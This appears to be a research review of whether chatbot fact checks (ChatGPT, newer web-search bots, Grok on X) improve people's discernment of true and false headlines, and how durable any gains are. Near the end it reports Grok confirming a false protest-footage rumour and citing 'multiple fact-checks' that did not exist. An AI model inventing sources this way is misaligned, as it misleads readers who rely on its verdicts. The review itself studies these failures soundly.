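# Do chatbot fact checks improve people's judgments of what is true?

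## What did the first large experiment on chatbot fact checks find?

Fact-checking means researching a public claim and publishing a verdict on whether it is true. Professional fact-checkers, who are journalists or organisations such as Full Fact and Snopes, publish their verdicts with sources, and there is reasonable evidence that this works. *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths* (Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that professional checks often reduce belief in false claims, especially among people already inclined to trust the fact-checker.

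Fact-checkers can't keep up with the volume of rumours. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, searched for fact checks of 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours that spread on Twitter around the 2022 US midterm elections. They found one for 63 of the rumours, or 47%. The median check came out four days after the rumour first appeared, and on average 79% of the posts about a rumour had already gone up by then. The number of fact-checking projects is also falling. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active projects worldwide in June 2026, after a year in which more than 30 stopped and 10 started.

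Two ways of checking more claims are now widely used. One is crowdsourcing. In Community Notes, on X (formerly Twitter), volunteers write and rate short corrections, and a note appears under a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The other is to ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Grok. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text to produce text. They reply in seconds to anyone who asks about any claim.

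Whether a chatbot's reply improves a reader's judgment of what is true is a separate question from whether the reply is correct. Researchers usually measure that judgment as discernment, which is the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false headlines they believe. For example, someone who believes seven of ten true headlines and three of ten false ones has a discernment of 70 − 30 = 40 percentage points. If a fact-checking tool makes them warier of everything, so that they believe five of the true headlines and one of the false, they believe fewer false headlines, but their discernment is still 50 − 10 = 40 points. Sharing discernment is calculated the same way, using the headlines a person would share instead of the ones they believe.

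### The experiment

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues ran the first large experiment to measure how a chatbot's fact checks affect discernment, and published it in PNAS in December 2024 as *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. They recruited 2,159 people in the United States, using quotas to match the population on gender, age, race, education and party. Everyone saw the same 40 political headlines, each with its image and opening sentence, laid out like a Facebook post. Twenty were true headlines from mainstream outlets such as the *New York Times* and Fox News, and the other twenty were false ones from the Snopes archive. Half of the 40 favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans.

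About half of the participants, the belief group, said for each headline whether they believed it. The rest, the sharing group, said whether they would consider sharing it online. The researchers kept the two groups apart because asking people about accuracy changes what they are willing to share. Each group had four conditions:

- a control condition, with the headline alone;
- a forced condition, with ChatGPT's fact check directly below the headline;
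- an optional condition, in which participants could click to reveal that same ChatGPT check;
- a human condition, with a fact check written by a person.

The ChatGPT replies date from 25 January 2023 and came from a version of GPT-3.5 that newer models have long superseded. For each headline, the researchers opened a new session and typed "I saw something today that claimed", followed by the headline and "Do you think that this is likely to be true?" They asked once per headline and did not name the publisher. Because the replies were paragraphs of hedged prose, three of the authors independently labelled each one true, false or unsure, and the majority label became the verdict.

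ChatGPT did well on the 20 false headlines, judging 18 false and being unsure about 2. It did poorly on the 20 true headlines, judging 3 true and 4 false and being unsure about 13. If unsure counts as a miss, it was right on 21 of the 40 headlines.

Even the 90% accuracy on false headlines slightly overstates the model's ability to check facts. Seventeen of the 20 came from sites that, according to the human fact checks, publish satire or fiction, with headlines such as "Trump Threatens To Sue Founding Fathers". The model could reject those with only a general sense of what is plausible. All 20 true headlines dated from August and September 2022, and the model's training data ended in 2021, so it had no record of the events. One of its four wrong verdicts on these concerned Donald Trump's promise to pardon some of the rioters of 6 January 2021. ChatGPT replied that, as of its 2021 cutoff,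 he had made no recent public statement of the kind.

### Effects on belief and sharing

ChatGPT's fact checks did not improve discernment, contrary to the prediction DeVerna and colleagues had preregistered. The table shows the change relative to the control condition in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Condition | Belief discernment | Sharing discernment |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT check, forced | −4.50 (−10.04 to +0.90) | −0.43 (−3.93 to +3.05) |
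| ChatGPT check, optional | −0.27 (−5.52 to +5.03) | −0.67 (−4.18 to +2.92) |
| Human check | +18.06 (+12.00 to +24.00) | +8.98 (+4.89 to +13.33) |

None of the four differences for ChatGPT is statistically significant, while both differences for human fact checks are. For comparison, belief discernment in the control condition was about 39 points and sharing discernment was only about 9, so people were nearly as willing to share false headlines as true ones.

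The interval for belief in the forced condition runs from a loss of ten points to a gain of less than one. The experiment therefore nearly rules out any appreciable average benefit from ChatGPT's checks, but it does not establish that they did harm.

Nearly all of the benefit of the human fact checks came from true headlines, where belief rose by 15.63 points. Belief in false headlines hardly changed. This partly explains why ChatGPT's fact checks didn't help even though it caught 90% of the false headlines. In this set of headlines, debunking false ones could do little to improve people's judgments, even when the fact checks were always right. Confirming true headlines could help much more, but ChatGPT confirmed only 3 of the 20 true ones.

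### Where the points went

The word "decrease" in the paper's title is based on a further analysis, in which DeVerna and colleagues split the headlines by ChatGPT's verdict and compared the forced condition with the control. In the forced condition, belief in true headlines that ChatGPT had called false was 12.75 points lower, and belief in false headlines it was unsure about was 9.12 points higher.

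These two effects account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points lost on average. That total is not in the paper but is calculated here from its figures. Belief in four of the 20 true headlines fell by 12.75 points each, which lowers belief in true headlines overall by 4/20 × 12.75 = 2.55 points. Belief in two of the 20 false headlines rose by 9.12 points each, which raises belief in false headlines overall by 2/20 × 9.12 = 0.91 points.

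The six bad replies out of 40 don't fully explain the harm. A regression in the paper's supplement, adjusted for age and education, estimates the change in belief for every combination of headline and verdict. The last column below, again calculated from the published figures, weights each estimate by its number of headlines.

| Headlines | ChatGPT's verdict | Number | Change in belief | Effect on discernment |
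|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | 4 | −12.0 | −2.4 |
| True | Unsure | 13 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| True | True | 3 | +4.8 | +0.7 |
| False | False | 18 | +2.9 | −2.6 |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.8 | −1.0 |
| All | | 40 | | −4.5 |

The losses totaled 6 points and the gains 1.5. The six bad replies accounted for 3.4 points of the loss. The other 2.6 came from the 18 false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false, because belief in those also rose slightly. That rise may not be real. It is significant in the regression but not in the simpler test on the raw data, so DeVerna and colleagues kept it out of the main text.

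If this effect is real, it is odd, because a correct debunking should lower belief. In the matching regression for the sharing group, willingness to share rose by 1.5 to 9.1 points in all five rows, whatever the verdict. In the raw data, the clearest rises were 11.09 points for true headlines correctly judged true, which is helpful, and 9.77 points for false headlines marked unsure, which is harmful. Perhaps serious-looking text under a headline makes people slightly more willing to believe or share it. The experiment can't test this because it had no condition with irrelevant text. If something like this happened, part of the 9-point rise for "unsure" was not caused by ChatGPT's uncertainty.

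The replies did contain useful information. A reader who believed every headline except those ChatGPT called false would have accepted 16 of the 20 true headlines and 2 of the 20 false ones. That is a discernment of 70 points, compared with about 57 for people given human checks. A reader who also rejected the "unsure" headlines would have accepted 3 true headlines and no false ones, for a discernment of 15, below the 39 of people who had no help. Participants had no way of knowing which policy was better. Of the 15 "unsure" headlines, 13 were true, but only because of which headlines the researchers happened to choose.

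People seem to be poor in general at telling accurate AI advice from inaccurate advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the belief data from this experiment along with nine other datasets, in which people judged such things as skin lesions and deepfake videos with advice from an AI system. When the advice contradicted a person's own judgment, people adopted it 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These averages cover ten quite different tasks and may not hold for headlines in particular, but they fit the pattern that accurate advice helps people much less when they cannot tell it from inaccurate advice.

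### How much weight the results can bear

The comparison of averages for the ChatGPT conditions is the most reliable part, because the researchers planned it in advance. The breakdown by verdict was exploratory, and some of its categories contain very few headlines. The finding about uncertainty and false headlines, probably the most quoted one, comes from two headlines. One was a satirical story about a Trump voter who wanted the restaurant chain Taco Bell shut down for being too Mexican. ChatGPT replied that someone with racist views might want that, which a reader could easily take as partial confirmation. Two headlines are too few to separate the effect of an unsure verdict from the effect of these particular replies.

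The evidence is stronger that belief fell when ChatGPT called true headlines false. This result is based on four headlines, the drop is larger, and its confidence interval (−18.67 to −6.89) is well below zero.

The experiment also had a condition with human-written fact checks, but it cannot show that people write better fact checks than machines do. The researchers added this condition at the request of the journal's reviewers and collected its data between March and June 2024, a year after the control data it is compared with. Its participants had therefore had another year to hear about the events of 2022. More importantly, the human checks differed from ChatGPT's in several ways. They were always correct and opened with a plain verdict, such as "The above claim is True." They also included an endorsement of the publisher or a warning about it. The check on a CNN story called CNN "a reputable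 and trustworthy news organization", and the checks on satire usually identified the site as satirical. ChatGPT was not given the publisher's name. Participants in the human condition also knew only that they would see fact-checking information, while those in the ChatGPT conditions knew that it came from ChatGPT.

The checks for false headlines came from another research project, and a co-author wrote the ones for true headlines, so they weren't the work of professional fact-checkers in the ordinary sense. The 18 points show that short, clear and correct checks with a cue about the source can raise discernment a good deal. An LLM that produced the same text might have done just as well.

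The most alarming result comes from the optional condition, but it is also the weakest evidence because participants chose which ChatGPT fact checks to open. Participants in the belief group opened the check for an average of 21.6 of the 40 headlines. When ChatGPT had correctly called a headline false, participants who opened the check were 29.35 points more likely to believe the headline than those who left it closed. DeVerna and colleagues say that this comparison cannot identify a causal effect. Someone who finds a headline half believable has more reason to open the check than someone who has already dismissed it.

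The experiment's figures make it very unlikely that opening a check raised belief in false headlines by 29 points. People opened checks for a little over half of the headlines, so an effect that large would have raised belief in false headlines by about 15 points across the whole optional condition, but in the regression it rose by half a point.

Another limit is that the results describe fairly careful readers, because the researchers excluded participants who failed an attention check. The check was a headline claiming that the sky is yellow, which the instructions had told participants to answer with "Yes". Between 50% and 67% of participants failed it in the conditions with a record of it. In the sharing group, the failure rate was also ten percentage points higher in the human condition than in the control, so the participants who remained in those two conditions may not be fully comparable.

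DeVerna and colleagues list other limits. They tested one version of ChatGPT with one prompt, and they had little research on how people phrase such questions. The forty political headlines were a small sample, and participants saw them in a survey rather than in a social media feed. In an interview for Dolan (2025), *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, DeVerna called the model "now outdated" and pointed out that participants saw a single response and could not ask a follow-up question.

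Changing the prompt did not fix this model's errors. In 2024 the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the same headlines again and made it answer only "True" or "False". It still identified 18 of the 20 false headlines, but it now called 13 of the 20 true ones false. That mistake, the most harmful in the experiment, was three times as common as before. When the researchers also asked for a rationale, the number fell only to 12.

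DeVerna and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the "breaking news problem". A model cannot assess events it has no information about, and recent events are what people most want checked. They suggest connecting models to trusted, up-to-date sources, for instance through live search. Some evidence already supported this when their paper came out. In *The perils and promises of fact-checking with large language models*, Quelle and Bovet (2024) had LLMs write search queries, retrieve material and then judge claims, and found that the LLMs did better with the retrieved context than without it. That study tested the accuracy of the models but not the judgment of readers. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), which did test readers, gave them a search-equipped chatbot they could question freely and reports more favourable results.

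## Do newer chatbots improve readers' judgments?

Chatbots that search the web judge far more headlines correctly than ChatGPT did in 2023, and in several newer experiments people judged claims more accurately after consulting one. The size of the improvement varied across experiments, and those that retested people later found no lasting benefit.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* reports the most detailed results, from two experiments that He, Horne and Nevo ran with 705 American adults. Each participant saw eight recent political headlines, a balanced mix of true and false, left-leaning and right-leaning. They rated their trust in each headline from 1 ("completely distrust") to 5 ("completely trust"), then had to discuss it with a chatbot for at least one exchange before rating it again. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT 5.1, searched the web live, and began its replies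 with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable.

The researchers built a left-leaning and a right-leaning version. Each could search only outlets on its own side and had instructions to convey that side's principles. In study 1, 412 people used each version for four headlines. In study 2, 293 people chose one version and used it for all eight headlines.

Both versions were usually right. The left-leaning one was correct on 90% to 91% of false headlines and 88% to 91% of true ones. The right-leaning one was correct on 85% to 91% of false headlines and 80% to 86% of true ones.

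These figures may overstate how well such a chatbot would do on a new rumour. The false headlines came from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, and the chatbot had instructions to cite fact-checking sources where it could. For many headlines it could therefore look up a published fact check. Wack, Duskin and Hodel found that many rumours have none, and on those a chatbot would have to do the research itself.

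### How far the verdicts moved readers

The table shows the average change in trust on the five-point scale.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust about as much as a correct verdict raised it. Wrong verdicts misled readers less about false headlines, raising trust by less than half a point. An "unverifiable" verdict lowered trust in false headlines in both studies, although not all the changes after that verdict were statistically significant. This makes it more likely that the opposite result in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment came from the wording of ChatGPT's two "unsure" replies rather than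 from uncertainty itself.

Seeing the evidence may help protect readers from wrong verdicts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a user study by Warren and colleagues in which people checked claims with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations did not make participants rely on the system too much, and participants often used the linked evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

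The figures from study 1 allow a rough estimate of how accurate a chatbot must be to do more good than harm. The calculation is only an illustration and does not appear in the paper. Suppose the chatbot correctly confirms a share *p* of true headlines and calls the rest false. The average change in trust in true headlines is then

0.93*p* − 0.96(1 − *p*),

which is positive when *p* is above 0.96/1.89, or about 51%. At 85% accuracy, trust in true headlines rises by about 0.65 points. For false headlines the matching expression is −0.78*p* + 0.45(1 − *p*), and trust falls, as it should, once accuracy passes about 37%.

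This assumes that the chatbot never answers "unverifiable", that the headlines it gets wrong are otherwise like those it gets right, and that readers react to each verdict in the same way however often the chatbot errs. In practice, people who had noticed a few errors would probably start to discount its verdicts. The test also uses an average, so a chatbot with 60% accuracy would pass while misleading readers about four true headlines in ten.

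The calculation also assumes that the verdict caused the whole change in trust, which the study's design can't confirm. Everyone had to chat with the bot before rating each headline again, so no group rated the headlines twice without a chat. Some of the change could come from taking a second look, or from participants sensing that the researchers expected them to change their answers. But a second look alone would not make trust in true headlines rise by a point after one verdict and fall by a point after the other. The chatbot very probably had an effect, though its size is less certain.

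### Why the results differ from the 2024 experiment

He, Horne and Nevo suggest three reasons they found improvements where DeVerna and colleagues did not. Their chatbot could search the web, and they had set it up for fact-checking. Their headlines all came from the previous six months, while those in the earlier experiment varied more in age. Their participants could also question a live chatbot instead of reading a screenshot of one reply.

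There is good independent evidence that web search makes chatbots more accurate. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested commercial chatbots on questions about recent news, with and without search. They answered 89% to 97% of the questions correctly with search and 51% to 61% without it. Grok 4 made fewer than one error a day with search and about twelve without it.

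But better verdicts can't be the whole explanation. If the readers in study 1 had received the same mix of verdicts that ChatGPT gave in 2023 (counting "unsure" as "unverifiable") and had reacted as the table shows, their trust in the true headlines would have fallen by 0.46 points and their trust in the false ones by 0.75. The gap between true and false would still have widened by about 0.3 points, whereas in the 2024 experiment it did not widen. This calculation isn't in either paper.

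So the readers themselves must have reacted differently, especially to correct debunkings. These lowered trust by about 0.8 points in the newer experiments but did not lower belief in the older one. Most of the false headlines in the older experiment were satire, which readers may not have believed much to begin with. The newer chatbot also gave a plain verdict with sources, while the older one gave a paragraph of hedged prose. Or the difference may come from the newer experiments asking the same people twice, which tends to produce larger changes than comparing separate groups if participants guess what the study is about. No experiment has yet tested these explanations separately.

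### A smaller effect against a control group

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with a proper control group, found a much smaller improvement. It tested about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore on genuine photographs with false captions. One photograph, of a 2020 parade in Amish Ohio, carried the claim that over 200,000 Amish voters had registered to vote for Trump in Pennsylvania in 2024.

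The researchers randomly assigned people to get no fact check, links to sources, a written explanation, or a conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot asked a question at each of five steps, such as whether the image matched the caption, and gave its verdict only at the end.

People in the chatbot group judged the claims more accurately than people in the control group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. In the researchers' item-by-item analysis, the gain was 0.07 points on a five-point scale. Neither the links nor the written explanation produced a significant gain. The researchers compared each format only with the control group, and the difference between the chatbot and the written explanation could easily be due to chance, so the results do not show that conversation works better than text.

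All three formats made people slightly less willing to share false claims, and the chatbot did no better at this than a list of links. Jaidka and colleagues did not count willingness to share true claims, so the result can't show whether people became more discerning or just more reluctant to share anything.

Their measure of belief has a similar weakness. It is the average accuracy of a person's ratings over all items, rather than the usual discernment score. If most of the items were false, people who simply became more suspicious would score higher. The paper describes the six items as "multimodal fake news" in one place and as a mixture of true and false in another.

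A newer system might do better, because the chatbot used Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, and followed a rigid script. One participant complained that it "just keeps saying the same thing". Jaidka and colleagues based the script on Sniffer, a specialised system that scored 88% on a benchmark of miscaptioned images, but Llama ran the conversations, so that score doesn't measure the chatbot's accuracy.

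A chatbot can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Jaidka and colleagues describe an earlier preregistered experiment by Jaidka and Furniturewala with 894 people in the United States and India. Participants who got political information from a chatbot were more confident than those who got the same content as a list, but they were worse at telling true claims from false ones.

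### Whether the chatbot's politics matter

He, Horne and Nevo were surprised by how little their chatbots' political leaning mattered. Participants saw a list of each chatbot's typical sources, such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC for the left-leaning version and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one, and most could tell which way it leaned. When they had a choice, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning version and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Yet a chatbot that seemed politically distant from the reader lowered trust in false headlines as much as one that seemed close. Distance made a clear difference only for true headlines that were far from the reader's politics. Trust in those headlines rose less when the chatbot also seemed distant than when it seemed moderate.

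But the two versions usually reached the same correct verdict, so the experiment shows that people will accept a correct verdict supported by partisan sources. It provides little evidence of how they would react if the chatbots contradicted each other.

People may also react differently to a chatbot with a public reputation. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, using fact checks from Grok and Perplexity, two chatbots that answer questions on X. The checks changed the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact checks have in other studies. Reactions split by party when participants knew that a check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Many Americans already have an opinion of Grok and its owner, Elon Musk, whereas participants in the experiments by He, Horne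 and Nevo had first encountered their chatbots only minutes earlier.

A direct test of reputation had a similar result. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. They told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view while staying truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's sources and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

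Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without the warning and by 0.86 points with it, a 28% smaller drop. The share of people who abandoned the belief completely was 34% without the warning and 22% with it. Participants who had read the warning wrote more and argued back more. The warning's effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. Participants read only one short warning, but politicians can repeat such messages for years.

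Some readers may still accept a label from an AI more readily than one from a person. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, Hegemann (2025) showed Republicans a simulated social media feed with posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. Posts carried a label from AI, other users or independent fact-checkers, or no label. Hegemann recruited 1,450 people and analysed the behaviour of 1,209.

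Taken together, the labels reduced engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%. They also widened the gap in engagement between true and false posts. AI labels worked best, while labels from independent fact-checkers did not reliably change people's behavior. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may regard AI as less biased.

The effect is small, at about one engagement in thirty, and a change in engagement may not reflect a change in belief. Engagement included reactions, reposts and comments, so a person who commented that a post was false counted as engaged. People may also stop reposting a claim while still believing it.

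### Whether the gains last

Jaidka and colleagues tested people again a week later, without help, and the chatbot group no longer had any advantage. The researchers also argue that this group declined relative to the control group, by 0.10 points on the five-point scale. That estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.09), and it measures change since the first session, when the chatbot group was ahead by roughly 0.07 points. A fall of 0.10 therefore leaves the group about level with people who had never used the chatbot. People given the links or the written explanation had not gained significantly in the first session, so they had little improvement to lose.

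Some results for single countries look worse. In one analysis of the Indian data, the fall was larger and statistically significant, and it was similar for claims the chatbot had never discussed. In Singapore, the fall appeared only for claims people had seen before, and in the United States there was no consistent change. Because there were so many separate comparisons, the safest conclusion is that the benefit disappeared within a week.

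A widely reported MIT Media Lab study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), makes the stronger claim that using AI leaves people worse at spotting false news on their own. The study recruited 105 people in the United States and Britain, 67 of whom completed it and passed its attention checks. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o with web search, judged them again, and finally judged new items alone.

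With the chatbot, participants' accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. This is close to a best case, because the researchers tested the chatbot beforehand and removed the six of 55 items it got wrong. Participants whose first answer was wrong changed it in 81% of conversations, far more often than people accepted correct advice in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed. A chatbot that argues its case for up to nine rounds may be much more persuasive than a bare recommendation, but the added persuasiveness helps only when the chatbot is right.

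The reported decline is a 15.3-point drop between week 0 and week 4 in people's scores on new items, which they judged alone straight after talking to the chatbot. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a fall compared with "before the study started", but the week 0 scores also came after a conversation with the chatbot.

Accuracy at the start of each session, before any AI help, is a better measure of lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 15.3 to a gain of 1.7. The study therefore found no evidence that people learned to detect false news, but it doesn't establish that they got worse. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness within a session could explain part of the larger fall. They also had no group that did the same task for a month without AI. That group's accuracy might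 have fallen too, because people got bored or because the later items were harder.

Danry told MIT News that chatbots that ask questions are better at teaching people to judge news than chatbots that give answers. In the study, people whose chatbot asked guiding questions did somewhat better on their own afterwards, but this correlation came from an exploratory analysis. The chatbot that Jaidka and colleagues tested also asked guiding questions, but its users kept no advantage after a week. They had only one session, so repeated practice might still work. Jaidka and colleagues propose a chatbot that demonstrates the whole check once and then leaves more of the steps to the user each time.

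### Combining judgments instead of giving advice

In all of these experiments, people see the chatbot's answer and decide whether to accept it. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure that removes this step. A person and an AI system each judge a claim without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person, who has seen neither answer, breaks the tie.

Berger and colleagues simulated this with their ten datasets by pairing people who had made judgments without AI help. In all ten, the procedure was more accurate than showing people AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When they pooled the data, the difference was 4.45 points.

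The tiebreaker procedure works because people rarely give up their own opinion but often reach the AI's answer independently. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. People who saw the AI's advice in that situation accepted it about half as often. When the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker rejected its answer only 47% of the time, while people who saw the wrong advice usually kept their own correct answer. The gains outweighed the losses because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

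That balance depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the people. If each person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability *h*² + 2*ha*(1 − *h*). If each person is right 70% of the time and the AI 77%, the procedure is right 81% of the time, more often than a person or the AI alone. If the AI is right 90% of the time, close to the best verdict accuracy in the experiments by He, Horne and Nevo, the procedure is right 87% of the time, so the AI would do better alone.

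The procedure also requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. It could help a platform or newsroom that must reach a verdict, but it doesn't help someone deciding alone whether to believe a post.

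## How is Grok used to check claims on X, and how accurate is it?

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Since 7 March 2025, people on X have been able to tag @grok in a reply to a post and get a public answer underneath. "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to the bot in its first six months on the platform, according to Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception.

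Renault and colleagues counted 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact checks to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, which implies a total of about 22 million. A September 2026 version of their paper lowers the count to 1,555,275.

Demand has not faded since. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) uses a 10% random sample of replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and included one of a few stock phrases, such as "is this true". The sample contained 47,899 requests, which implies roughly 8,000 a day across X for those phrases alone. Renault and colleagues' total, which covers every English phrasing and both bots, works out to about the same number per day.

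Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok between 7 March and 28 May 2025. Users asked whether something was true in 17.8% of the exchanges and asked for information in another 36.6%.

Several differences between the studies probably explain the gap between 7.6% and 17.8%. Bobek and colleagues included all languages, and fewer than half of their prompts were in English. They covered only Grok's first twelve weeks on X, when many people were trying it out. An LLM read each exchange in context and assigned it one of nine purposes, so a question could count as verification however the user phrased it. Checking a claim is hard to distinguish from asking for information, and the LLM's labels matched those of two research assistants only moderately well (a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5). The true share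 for Grok may lie between the two figures.

### Who asks, and who sees the answer

In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 76.8% of Grok users sent a single prompt and only 1.5% sent five or more. The median reply arrived in 2.68 minutes, and by early 2026 Wack and Warren measured a median of 59 seconds. The longer delay is before anyone asks Grok. In spring 2025, the median request for verification came six hours after the post it was about.

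Few people besides the person who asked see Grok's public replies. The median reply in spring 2025 had 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies, so Grok's answers mostly affect the asker's own judgment. X has since restricted access somewhat, and at busy times only paying subscribers get a reply.

Renault and colleagues found that users who ask Grok for fact checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who ask Perplexity are more likely to be Democrats. Supporters of both parties ask about posts by Republicans more often than posts by Democrats.

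Of the posts that Grok called either true or false in early 2026, it judged 51.4% true. This matters because confirming true headlines produced nearly all the benefit of human fact checks in the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues. But only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence, so readers of most answers had little basis for deciding whether to believe them.

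Some people who tag Grok already have an opinion and want to make a point. Wack and Warren used an LLM to judge the sincerity of requests, and it classed 24.4% as rhetorical or containing no real question. Tagging Grok may also help people dispute a post without drawing personal attacks. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 that used Grok, on five topics including vaccines and election denial. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 human corrections (72%) had drawn at least one personal attack on the corrector, while none of the Grok corrections had.

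The difference is striking, but the study is small and nobody assigned people to one method or the other. The Grok group also included replies that merely asked the bot whether a claim was true, which is less provoking than telling someone they are wrong. The sample was limited to corrections with at least one reply. Grok's answer could have met that condition, so some of the Grok corrections may have had no human response. Caramancion did not measure whether either sort of correction changed anyone's mind.

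### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues had human fact-checkers rate 100 posts that Grok and Perplexity had also rated. Grok's ratings agreed with the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time. Many posts on X mix fact with opinion or leave out context, so experts can reasonably disagree about them. Both bots were still significantly below the human rate.

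In the September 2026 version of Wack and Warren's paper, which has a larger sample than the earlier version, three hired professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. Grok 3, the 2025 model behind the bot's replies, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The gap between these rates is smaller than in the earlier version.

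An agreement rate of 57.9% doesn't mean that Grok was wrong about the other 42.1%, because the fact-checker was sometimes the one in error. A simple model, which is not in the paper, gives a sense of the difference. Suppose every post has one correct label, each fact-checker finds it with probability *q*, and mistakes are independent and fall evenly on the two other labels. Two fact-checkers then agree with probability

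*q*² + (1 − *q*)²/2,

which equals 59.3% when *q* is about 75%. If Grok is right with probability *g*, it agrees with a fact-checker with probability

*gq* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *q*)/2,

and this equals 57.9% when *g* is about 73%. Putting the figures from the 100 posts through the same formulas gives about 79% for the fact-checkers and 65% for Grok. The assumptions are crude, since real mistakes cluster on the hard posts, but somewhere around two-thirds to three-quarters is a more sensible reading of Grok's accuracy in 2025 than "barely half".

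Versions of Grok that the researchers queried directly through its programming interface (API) agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did. Their rate of agreement did not differ significantly from the rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with each other. So part of the bot's weakness may come from how X deploys it or from the version it was running, and X could fix either.

The answer a person gets also depends on which bot they ask. On posts that both bots rated in 2025, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the post true and the other called it false, so if the post had a clear answer, at least one bot badly misled its reader. Wack and Warren repeated the comparison on requests from early 2026, using a Perplexity model with web search to judge each post's central claim. Where both models reached a clear verdict, Perplexity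 agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. These figures leave out uncertain cases, which makes agreement look higher, and two models that read the same web pages can make the same mistakes.

### Breaking news, images and video

Grok can do badly on a fresh rumour, particularly one that depends on a picture, and average accuracy figures hide this. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, published in June 2025 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), traced what happened to an AI-generated video that appeared to show Tel Aviv's airport in ruins and had reached 6.8 million views. The man who posted it insisted that it was real and challenged others to check with Grok. When he tagged Grok himself, its reply contradicted him.

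Other users then tagged Grok 353 times under the same post, and it replied 312 times. The answers varied widely, sometimes within a minute. Some put the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and some cited writing that was not in the video. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of the replies confirmed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok began citing the note within about a minute of its first known appearance and used it 67 times to say that the video was fake, though it still called the video real in a few replies.

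Most of the earlier replies were right, but each user typically saw only one. Asking the same question several times would have exposed the problem. For the same reason, Grok can be more useful to researchers than to readers. In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) introduced a public tracker that shows the median Grok reply for heavily queried posts, and advised people not to trust a single answer about fast-moving news.

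In October 2025, Grok confirmed a false rumour that the broadcaster MSNBC's aerial footage of a "No Kings" protest against the Trump administration in Boston came from the Women's March of January 2017. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* (2025) reports that Grok relied partly on a Community Note that someone had proposed but raters had not approved. The note contained no evidence for the 2017 date. Grok also cited "multiple fact-checks" that did not exist.

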